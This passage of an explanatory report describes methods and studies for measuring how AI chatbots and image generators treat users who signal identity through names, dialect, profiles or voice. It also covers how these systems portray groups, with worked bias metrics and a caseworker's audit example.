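Stating the identity outright removes that ambiguity but creates another problem. Weeber and colleagues tried six cues on seven models and looked for differences by age, gender and race in 24 combinations of attribute and task. With a name in the system prompt (the instructions that a developer places before a conversation), they found a statistically significant difference between groups in 1 of the 24 combinations. With an identity stated in the user's own message, they found a difference in 20 of the 24. With real people's earlier conversations, which they consider the most natural of their cues, they found a difference in 9. They suggest that a model may read an unprompted "I am 60" as a request for advice suited to a 60-year-old, which seems plausible, since a person who mentions their age usually has a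 reason. A tester might therefore report widespread bias or almost none, depending on whether they used only stated identities or only names in the system prompt.

### Swapping the cue

Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They wrote 14,440 questions about health, salaries and the law whose right answers don't depend on the asker's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. They signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, through names, stated identities and earlier conversations. For race, they also used African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered the resulting 14.8 million prompts with a yes, a no or a dollar figure.

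For each question, the researchers calculated how far each cue moved the average answer from the answer with no cue. This gives each cue a list of shifts, one per question. The correlation *r* between two lists measures how consistently the two cues move the same answers in the same way, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
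| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The 0.99 correlation between name lists may mainly reflect the effect of including any name in a prompt, because the shifts for Black and white names also correlated at about 0.99. Across all cues, shifts for Black and white users under the same cue correlated at 0.98, while shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only 0.66.

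For each cue, the researchers also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine pairs of model and task (three of each), at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count was the same for gender. They then compared each cue's conclusion (better for Black users, better for white users, or no difference) with the one most cues supported in that pair. Individual cues disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect disagreed in six of the nine pairs and earlier conversations in five, but names rarely did. The majority isn't necessarily correct, however, and names were unlikely to disagree with it because three of the seven or eight cues in each vote were name lists, which tend to give similar results.

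Most of these reversals are small. GPT-5.2's ratios ran from 0.993 to 1.077 for health advice, from 0.959 to 1.024 for legal advice and from 0.999 to 1.018 for salaries, and with so many prompts even a 1% gap can be statistically significant. If a tester had decided beforehand that only gaps above 5% mattered, no pair would have produced opposite verdicts about race. But in at least four of the nine pairs, one cue produced a gap above 5% while another produced almost none, so whether the system passed would still have depended on the choice of cue.

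### Why the cues disagree

One of the two mechanisms Tonneau and colleagues propose is that cues differ in how strongly they lead a model to infer the user's group. They showed the models the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered correctly more than 99% of the time, and OLMo did so 65% of the time. When the cue was a name, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. When it was dialect, GPT-5.2 did so in 10% of cases. When the cue was earlier conversations, every model answered "Black" less than 2% of the time.

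The other mechanism is that a cue changes the text in ways that have nothing to do with race. The researchers measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Prompts without a cue averaged grade 6.1. Dialect lowered the average by 0.7, and names raised it by a little over 1. Adding an earlier conversation raised it by about 5 and made the prompt four to seven times as long.

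To see how much each mechanism mattered, they fitted a regression for every pair of model and task:

$$y = \alpha_q + \beta_1(\text{race inferred}) + \beta_2(\text{race signalled}) + \beta_3(\text{reading grade}) + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the model's answer, *α<sub>q</sub>* is a separate baseline for each question and *ε* is what the other terms leave unexplained. Reading grade predicted the answers in all nine pairs, and the race that the model inferred predicted them in seven. In those seven, inferred race had a larger effect than the race that the researchers had signalled. GPT-5.2 recommended asking for $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, $238 more when the cue signalled a Black user, and $254 less for each extra grade of reading level. Llama was 5 percentage points more likely to answer yes to a health question when it inferred a Black user, and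 1.2 points less likely for each extra grade. By that estimate, the five extra grades that come with an earlier conversation would make Llama about 6 points less likely to answer yes, a slightly larger effect than that of inferred race.

The evidence that the text itself affects outcomes is stronger than the evidence that inferred race does. With controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, inferred race remained statistically significant in only four of the nine pairs, none of them GPT-5.2's. The models also guessed race in a separate prompt, so it is unclear whether they made the same inference while giving advice. OLMo provides the clearest evidence for an effect of the text itself, because dialect changed its outcomes by 4% to 8% even though it never inferred from dialect that a user was Black.

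Reading level can't be the whole explanation either. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed thousands of real people's conversations before questions of the same kind and found that the topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the advice. Models recommended higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about job hunting. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and nobody has explained why. Where groups differed significantly, the salary gap between the two furthest apart averaged $360, while individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

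However, some groups discuss certain topics more than others do. Younger people talked more about finding work, which helps to explain why models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. If a tester gives every group conversations on the same topic, this gap disappears from the results, although it would remain in ordinary use. Testers can match topics to support a claim about how the system reacts to people's identity, or leave them unmatched to support a claim about what each group receives in practice.

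The same study gives a reason for caution in the tenants' case. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, had to guess seven attributes of each user from one conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of them, gender and proficiency in English.

### Dialect

Much of the interest in dialect as a cue comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and ask what the speakers are like. In the adapted version, a model reads a tweet and completes a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be". One set of tests used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. Another used unrelated tweets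 in each dialect, because people who speak differently often talk about different things. Both sets gave broadly the same results.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about Black people explicitly, its strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When they asked about the writers of tweets in African American English, the strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, speakers of the dialect were matched with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements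 about Black people more positive without clearly changing the hidden associations. A tester who only stated the user's race would have found only GPT-4's positive associations.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the stereotypes, and concluded that neither could. But they tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and they measured third-person fairness by having the models judge a speaker. A chatbot could judge a writer negatively and still explain the eviction rules well to that writer.

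Later models show the same associations. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them, including DeepSeek-V3, still rated the dialect versions worse when scoring the same pairs of tweets for 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together, and also when the prompt named the dialect. An explicit label therefore doesn't always reduce a model's bias. GPT-4 may have learned to describe Black Americans favourably as a group without learning to do the same for their dialect.

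Dialect is also the hardest cue to write, because a clumsy imitation would test how a model responds to parody rather than to the dialect. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their questions, then had a native speaker of African American English check all 546 phrases used to build the prompts. The speaker corrected two, which is a good result for machine translation, though one person can't speak for everyone who uses a dialect.

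### Stored profiles

A stored profile can signal several things about a user at once. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used profiles of 30 invented people, each in two versions, one with money, connections and opportunities and one without. The researchers put each profile into the system prompt of 15 models, which then took a standard test of emotional understanding. In one item, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model must choose what he most likely feels (joy). The user's circumstances should not affect the answer, because the question is about Kevin. The researchers removed nine items where human annotators thought the user's circumstances might matter.

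| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 66.7% | 67.0% | 66.3% |

Six models, most of them among the stronger ones, were significantly more accurate for the advantaged user. Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate for the disadvantaged one, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Results were just as mixed when the profiles varied only in age, gender, religion and ethnicity. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while a small Qwen model did much better for Muslim and non-binary users. Fang and colleagues conclude that memory favours privileged people, which holds for several of these models but not in general.

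Much of the drop in the table may come from distraction rather than from the group a profile signals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding even the advantaged profile lowered the score by almost 11 points, while the scores for the two profiles differed by less than 3. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that irrelevant memories often interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants, whoever the user is. A tester can separate the effect of distraction from the effect of group by adding a third profile of the same length that reveals nothing about the user's group.

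Real memories also differ from these profiles. In the donated ChatGPT accounts that Dash and colleagues examined, the 65 people with any memories had about 32 each, and 52% of the entries described a state of mind, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. A single paragraph about a user's wealth and family is a much more concentrated signal than a collection of such entries.

### Voice

Users can leave out their name or their age, but they can't speak without a voice. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight models that process sound directly instead of a transcript. They used 1,370 recordings in which a man and a woman of similar age and accent spoke the same everyday words. After each recording, the model chose which of two terms better described the speaker, for example "lawyer" or "legal assistant",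 or "logical" or "emotional". The researchers summarised the choices as a log odds ratio:

$$\text{LOR} = \ln \frac{N(\text{man, male term}) \times N(\text{woman, female term})}{N(\text{woman, male term}) \times N(\text{man, female term})}$$

*N* is the number of times the model gave speakers of a given sex a term that stereotypes link to men or to women. A score of zero means no association. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 for professions, meaning its odds of choosing a stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. Models that were good at identifying a speaker's gender showed more stereotyping, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified gender correctly 99% of the time.

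When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same words as text, with a man's or a woman's name in front, its score for professions fell to 0.23. They found the same pattern in nearly every model and conclude that voice amplifies discrimination, but they changed the cue from a voice to a name when they changed the medium. These cues aren't interchangeable, just as a name and a dialect aren't, so a text version that stated the speaker's gender would have made the comparison stronger. Their evidence about pitch is more direct. Lowering the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest removed the significant difference in the adjectives the models chose for the two groups, so the models were reacting at least partly to pitch, which also varies among women and among men.

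The same researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 44% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred their gender or ethnicity. Strong concern was five times as common among people who had never used a chatbot as among daily users, so voice systems could put off some of the people they are supposed to reach.

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned voices with six English accents, had each ask three models the same questions, and compared the replies. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Even so, 18 human raters who didn't know the accents found the replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than those to American voices. The replies were equally polite, but the less helpful ones tended to be short and generic. Ratings from an AI judge (a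 language model that rates the replies) showed a similar pattern, but no significant overall effect of accent.

Each accent came from only one man and one woman, so something peculiar to those speakers, such as their speed, could have caused the gap. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that speeding up or slowing down cloned speech affected models' results noticeably more than changing its volume did. Testers who use voices need several speakers for each group, matched for speed.

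### Is there an effect of race to measure?

A critic could object that if every cue produces a different result, there is no "race effect", and a study that claims to have found one has only measured how models respond to certain names or tweets. Tonneau and colleagues accept most of this, arguing that such effects are responses to particular signals and that the total effect for a group depends on how often its members send each signal. Hiring experiments that use names have the same limit.

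The effect of a cue is still worth knowing if real users send it. A tenant whose profile lists Polish as her first language gets whatever reply that profile produces, even if her name alone would have changed nothing. The objection is stronger for OLMo, which never inferred that the dialect's speakers were Black, but they still got different advice, so the harm to them doesn't depend on what the model inferred. The cause does affect which fix will work. An instruction to ignore race may do nothing if the model is reacting to grammar, and when Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, the instruction helped only with political questions. The cause also affects who else gets different advice, because white users who write in a similar way may get it too. "Requests in African American English get different answers" is therefore a safer conclusion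 than "the model treats Black users differently".

### Checking a cue before using it

Tonneau and colleagues recommend auditing each cue before drawing conclusions about a group. The caseworker can do most of this in an afternoon. To check her four candidate cues for a non-native speaker, she starts by asking the chatbot's underlying model, in a separate conversation, whether each sample message comes from a native speaker, a non-native speaker or someone whose background is unclear. She includes messages with no cue because some models default to one group. Llama and OLMo, for example, classified nearly everyone without a cue as white.

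Next she compares each version's length and reading level with those of the original message. The Flesch–Kincaid formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it scores "landlord say I go end of month" as easy reading despite the missing grammar. She therefore also checks by hand that every version contains the same facts. If a cue adds text, she prepares a version with a neutral addition of the same length, such as a note about the tenant's preferred contact hours, and measures the cue's effect against that version.

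Then several non-native speakers read the wording. They can use the three criteria that Tonneau's reviewer applied: whether the meaning is unchanged, whether a person would really write this, and whether the rewriting added any stereotypes. For learners' English, she needs readers with different first languages, since Polish and Vietnamese speakers tend to make different mistakes.

Finally she runs the test with all four cues and reports each result separately (all figures invented):

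| Cue | Model infers a non-native speaker | Change in reading grade | Fall in average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language field in the profile | 97% | +0.1 | 0.05 |
| "English is not my first language" | 99% | +0.2 | 0.02 |
| Foreign name | 21% | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Same facts in a learner's English | 88% | −1.4 | 0.12 |

The result for the name is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the model seldom inferred anything from the name. A large fall in helpfulness would still have mattered, though, as OLMo and the accent study both show. The learner's English has the largest effect, but it also reads more simply, so she adds a version in plain, correct English at the same reading level. If helpfulness falls by 0.12 there too, the chatbot is probably giving less helpful answers to anyone who writes simply, including native speakers who left school early. If she reported only the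 average of the four falls, 0.05, the city would not learn that writing like a learner lowers helpfulness more than twice as much as registering as one.

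## Measuring how an AI system portrays groups

When the caseworker changes an identity cue, she learns how the chatbot treats the person using it. AI systems also depict people who take no part in the conversation, such as the doctor in a bedtime story, the family on a poster or a companion character with a name and an ethnicity. A tester examines these portrayals by sending the same request many times and describing the outputs as a set, because a single picture of a male doctor, like a single vague reply, proves little. Researchers count how often each group appears, look for traits and roles associated with particular groups, measure how much a group's members differ from each other in the outputs, and check whether any groups are missing or confused with others.

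### Counting who appears

The simplest measure compares each group's share of the outputs with a reference distribution, meaning the facts or the stated ideal that the tester has chosen for comparison. Total variation distance (TVD) turns the comparison into one number:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left| P(g) - Q(g) \right|$$

*P(g)* is group *g*'s share of the outputs, and *Q(g)* is its share of the reference. The result is the fraction of outputs that would have to show someone from a different group for the two distributions to match.

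In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used TVD to test three low-cost image generators. They wrote 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", generated 100 images for each, and compared the races shown with US census data. TVD averaged 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. These averages don't show which groups are underrepresented. Imagen 4 Fast had one of the better scores, but it never reached the census share of Black people for any prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion had the worst score but produced the darkest and most varied skin tones.

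Counting also requires someone to label the race of the people in the pictures, because they are not real and have no recorded race. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the images, then labelled 300 themselves as a check. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 between two of the researchers and averaged 0.72 between those researchers and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.46, because Gemini labelled many faces as Hispanic that the researchers considered white. Gender is easier to label in stories, since pronouns usually indicate it. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, made the nurse a woman in 90% of its stories about nurses.

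The result can also depend on which images the tester counts together. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) used 25 prompts from real university course materials to generate 500 images with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. In the GPT Image 2 images, they counted 125 men among the 134 people shown alone (93%) and 240 among the 460 people shown in groups (52%). Men make up about 74% of computer science undergraduates in the US survey they cite, so the images of one person over-represent men by 19 percentage points and the group images under-represent them by 22. Pooling everyone gives 61% men, which doesn't match the share in either kind of image.

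The wording of a prompt also affects the results. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew women in 0.8% of its images of "a human being" and in 72.5% of its images of "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women for all four phrases, 94% overall. A tester who had tried only "someone" would have concluded that both generators mostly draw women.

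### Choosing the reference distribution

Suppose a tester asks an image generator for "a nurse" 100 times and gets 96 women and 4 men. In the country where she works, 88% of nurses are women. She decided beforehand that a gap of up to 10 percentage points would be acceptable. These figures are invented, but the 88% is realistic. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) cites official US statistics in which women were 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025.

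| Reference distribution (invented figures) | Women in the reference | Women in the images | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual workforce | 88% | 96% | +8 points | Acceptable |
| An ideal of equal shares | 50% | 96% | +46 points | Not acceptable |

The same 100 images pass one test and fail the other. If the developer changes the generator so that 70 of the images show women, they will fail both tests, at 18 points below the first reference and 20 points above the second. No set of images can pass both, because the first test requires between 78 and 98 women and the second between 40 and 60. The tester therefore has to justify her choice of reference before she looks at any images.

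Using the workforce figure as the benchmark favors accuracy. A hospital that illustrates a report on its own staff with equal numbers of men and women would mislead its readers. But accurate pictures can also pass on the effects of past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues note that 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a generator should reproduce that share or show a more equal future. Equal shares make more sense for a campaign to recruit men into nursing, or for children's stories, which don't claim to describe the workforce. But applying an ideal regardless of context leads to overcorrection, as when Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Equal shares are also harder to define for race than for gender because they depend on how many races the tester lists.

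Mucher and colleagues leave the choice to the schools and other institutions that buy these systems. They describe their method as not relying on an implicit definition of fairness, which is only partly true. A TVD score calculated from the US census treats the census as the target, as they acknowledge when explaining the metric. Someone who used the world's population instead would expect far more Asian faces, and Stable Diffusion might no longer have the worst score.

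A tester who decides to compare a model's output with real-world data still has to choose which data to use. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared images from four older versions of Stable Diffusion with US employment data. One prompt asked for "a cleaner". Women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeepers, so they used a weighted average of 46%. Between 8% and 20% of the cleaners in the images were women. That is 9 to 21 percentage points too few if "cleaner" means a janitor, and 69 to 81 points too few if it means a housekeeper.

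The result also depends on which country's statistics are used for comparison. Earlier research found that image generators exaggerated the gender imbalance in US employment statistics, but *BAFIS* (2026) found no such exaggeration relative to German statistics. The prompts in that comparison were also in German, so the change of statistics may not explain the whole difference.

Testers also need to justify how large a gap they will accept. In the invented example, men appear only a third as often as they do in the workforce (4% instead of 12%), though the gap of 8 percentage points may sound small. A tester who worries that boys never see a male nurse should set her threshold on the ratio rather than the difference in points.

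### Linking groups to traits and roles

A set of hospital stories could have equal numbers of men and women and still make the men give all the orders. To detect this, a tester scores each output for a trait and compares the groups' averages:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s}$$

Here the two averages are the mean scores of groups *A* and *B*, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A *d* of 0.5 means that the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. For roles, a tester can simply compare percentages, such as how often the women and the men in the stories are in charge. (A related measure for pairs of replies to different users, the net stereotype rate, subtracts the replies that reverse a harmful stereotype from those that follow it.)

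The main weakness of this measure is that the person or program assigning the scores may share the bias. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) took unusual care with this problem in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They prompted 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, for images of people from 14 racial, ethnic and national categories in eight occupations, without mentioning looks. They then scored the faces with programs trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. Both of the main programs scored faces from prompts for white people higher than faces from prompts for Black and Nigerian people in every generator.

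To check whether the scoring programs were themselves biased toward white faces, the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. White faces scored higher in those photographs, by 0.23 standard deviations on one program and 0.38 on the other. The gaps were larger among the generated faces, at 0.61 and 0.74, so the programs' bias accounts for only part of the result.

A second check, against ratings from 550 American adults, was less reassuring. The programs' scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), and on one question a developer relying on the programs would have reported progress when the human ratings showed the opposite. That question was how much more attractive Midjourney's faces were than photographs. Between versions 6 and 8, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the programs' scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on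 a seven-point scale in the human ratings.

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether such portrayals affect anyone. In a simulated hiring task, 570 American adults judged job candidates, some of whom had an AI-generated face on their profile. People who had seen those faces later recommended an interview for 72.5% of a set of real candidates, while people who had seen only ordinary photographs recommended 77.4% of the same set. This is direct evidence that a skewed portrayal can make real people less likely to get an opportunity, which counting alone can't provide. But the researchers chose especially attractive AI faces, so typical ones may have less effect, and the experiment didn't test the racial gap.

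Researchers can use questionnaires to score AI characters that talk. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied AI companions that play a character of a stated race. They wrote 300 short character descriptions that combined five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. Three small models played each character and filled in two psychological questionnaires, on aggression and submissiveness. Each model filled in each questionnaire three times per character, for a total of 5,400 completed questionnaires.

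| Difference from an otherwise identical white man, in points | GPT-5-nano | Ministral 14B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian man, submissiveness (scale 16 to 80) | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Asian man, aggression (scale 29 to 145) | −10.3 | +9.2 | not significant |
| Black man, aggression | not significant | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Hispanic man, aggression | not significant | +24.6 | +9.5 |
| Indigenous man, aggression | not significant | +32.5 | +10.3 |

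All three models portrayed Asian men as more submissive, and the two open models portrayed Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men as more aggressive. GPT-5-nano showed no significant difference in aggression for those three groups. All three models portrayed poorer characters as both more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones. GPT-5-nano's developer may have reduced racial stereotypes but not class stereotypes.

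The choice of comparison group affects these results, much as the choice of a reference distribution would. Averaged over gender, income and age, Indigenous characters scored between 103 and 108 for aggression in all three models. White characters scored 97 in GPT-5-nano and 94 in Qwen, but only 76 in Ministral. Ministral's large gaps therefore come mostly from its unusually low scores for white characters, although a table of differences makes it look as if the model had made everyone else unusually aggressive. The questionnaires also record only the ratings a model picks for a character, and a companion that "agrees" with a statement about fighting may never say anything hostile to a user.

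### Measuring variety within a group

A portrayal can have the right numbers and no offensive traits but still make every member of a group alike. To measure within-group variety, researchers convert each picture or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together, and calculate how similar the items are. Mucher and colleagues use a homogeneity gap:

$$H = \text{average similarity within the group} - \text{average similarity to other groups}$$

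In all three generators, images classified as Black resembled each other more than images of other groups did. Subtracting a group's similarity to other groups from its internal similarity gives a gap, but this gap is a flawed measure of how varied the group is because it also rises when the group looks different from the others. Suppose two groups both have an internal similarity of 0.40, but one has a similarity of 0.30 to everyone else and the other 0.20 (invented figures). Their gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, even though they are equally varied. Testers should therefore report the within-group figure separately and, where they can, compare it with the same figure for photographs of real people.

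*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), compares language models' answers with those of real people. Some companies sell simulated survey respondents, and the study tested whether language models could represent the groups they imitate. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, some participants answered open questions as themselves, while people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also prompted four models, including GPT-4, to answer the same questions from the perspective of that identity. They collected 100 answers from each source.

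The models' answers were less varied than group members' own answers for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, such as degrees of hardship, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three. When asked to answer as non-binary people, for instance, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. The non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

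The study also measured misportrayal, which it defines as sounding more like outsiders' imitations than like members. For each model answer, the researchers found the most similar answer in each set of human answers. Their comparison amounts to

$$M = \bar{d}_{\text{members}} - \bar{d}_{\text{outsiders}}$$

where the two terms are the average distances to the closest answer from a member and from an outsider. A positive *M* means that the model sounds more like the outsiders. They repeated the comparison with five other measures of distance, which gave 24 results for each identity across the four models. When the question was what life is like for the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being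 able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, the effect disappeared.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute these faults to the way models learn. Text on the internet seldom states who wrote it, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in descriptions written by people who aren't blind. Training also rewards the most probable answer over the full range of answers. They predict that newer models trained in the same way will have the same faults, but they ran their tests in the summer of 2023 on models far weaker than today's.

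They tried to remedy this by making GPT-4's choice of words more random. That raised one variety score to the human level, but only at a setting where the model wrote gibberish, so a tester who measures variety also has to check that the outputs make sense. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to what Black participants had written, though it didn't close the gap.

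### Finding groups that are missing or mistaken for others

If a group makes up a share *p* of the reference distribution, the chance that it is missing from *n* independent outputs by bad luck is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If 12% of nurses in the reference are men, a generator that matched it would still produce ten images of only women about 28% of the time, so ten images are too few to show that it underrepresents men. A hundred images would all show women about three times in a million. Balestri's audit found absences that chance can't explain. The labelling software found no Black or Asian person among 1,600 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and nobody Middle Eastern among 1,600 from GPT Image 1.5. Even a group with a share of just 1% would be absent from only about one in ten million sets of that size. Both generators drew white people at least 95% of the time.

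This calculation works only for groups that the tester thought to list. Mucher and colleagues put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders into "Other" because image classifiers identify them unreliably, so their audit could not have shown whether either group was missing. People who belong to a group can identify problems that such an audit misses. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues held workshops on how image generators represent cultures. A participant from Myanmar said he had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a recognisable picture of anything from the culture of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority there.

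An image generator can also name a group correctly but draw a different one. Evaluators from Qazaqstan told Kiden and colleagues that pictures of their country included Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese, Georgian and Russian elements. A German-speaking Swiss evaluator recognised the leather shorts in pictures of Switzerland as Bavarian, but her French-speaking compatriots did not. An automatic count would miss such errors, because software that labels a face "Asian" would record the Qazaq person as present. Kiden and colleagues describe automated tests that check images for listed items, such as foods or landmarks, and hybrid tests that add human ratings. Mistakes that nobody thought to list are easier to find by asking people who know the group well what they see in the pictures.

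### Who decides that a portrayal is demeaning

Kiden and colleagues had planned to write a checklist that anyone could apply. Cultural experts in their workshops talked them out of it, arguing that only members of a culture, who know the context, can judge how a picture portrays it. The researchers developed a six-step procedure instead:

1. Evaluators write a short statement of who they are and how they belong to the culture.
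2. The group fixes the exact prompts, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in Uganda".
3. Before seeing any pictures, the evaluators write down what they expect the pictures to include and leave out.
4. They generate at least three images for each prompt.
5. Each evaluator rates every image for realism, stereotypes, demeaning content and the feelings it provokes.
6. The group discusses the ratings.

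Including the workshops, 59 people from 19 countries took part in the project. For the evaluation, small groups from eight countries, each with a researcher and two or three other people, rated 312 images from Gemini. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and demeaning content in about half of those. Ratings varied widely by country. The Ugandan group considered 60% of its images demeaning, partly because Gemini drew poor, rural scenes even for the capital, Kampala. The Nigerian group considered 3% of its images demeaning. The Swiss group found every image stereotypical but none demeaning, because the clichés were the ones Switzerland uses to attract tourists.

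Members of the same group disagreed too. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The Swiss scored 1 on demeaning content because nobody flagged anything, but six of the other groups scored between −0.22 and 0.19. These values are low partly because some groups flagged few images. If two raters each flag 5 images out of 100 and have only one in common, they agree on 92 of the 100, but alpha is only 0.16.

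Still, the disagreements reflected differences among the evaluators rather than random slips. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, thought a picture that both men liked was demeaning. In the South Korean group, only the youngest member objected to faces with double eyelids, a feature that Korean beauty standards prize. Irish evaluators living abroad minded the many pints of Guinness more than those at home did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard from foreigners. With three or four people in a group, replacing one could change the result.

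This weakens the argument for leaving the decision to members, but the alternatives also have problems. Researchers can apply one definition consistently to many systems, which is the purpose of Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy of demeaning acts, but they won't notice that the leather shorts are wrong. Crowd workers, whom researchers pay online for small tasks, are cheap enough to hire by the hundred, and a large sample gives a stable average. But that average reflects the standards of whoever signs up, as Alvero and colleagues acknowledge about their American raters, and it can hide the objections of the few people whom a picture insults. None of these studies had researchers, crowd workers and group members rate the same portrayals, so they can't show how much the three groups' ratings differ. In the Korean case, the researcher objected and the two outside evaluators saw nothing wrong.

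Users are a fourth possible judge, but interviews by Claire and colleagues suggest that their satisfaction is a poor guide. Twelve people who used AI companions talked to two versions of a character whose race and gender they had chosen. One version was instructed to bring up its race and the other to have no race. Participants didn't know which was which. Most preferred the version without a race, and some thought it played the chosen race better. Several had expected stereotypes, such as emotional women or polite Asians, and some were disappointed when a character didn't fit their idea of the group. Training companions to please such users could produce more stereotypes, and the people being caricatured would have no say because they aren't in the conversation.

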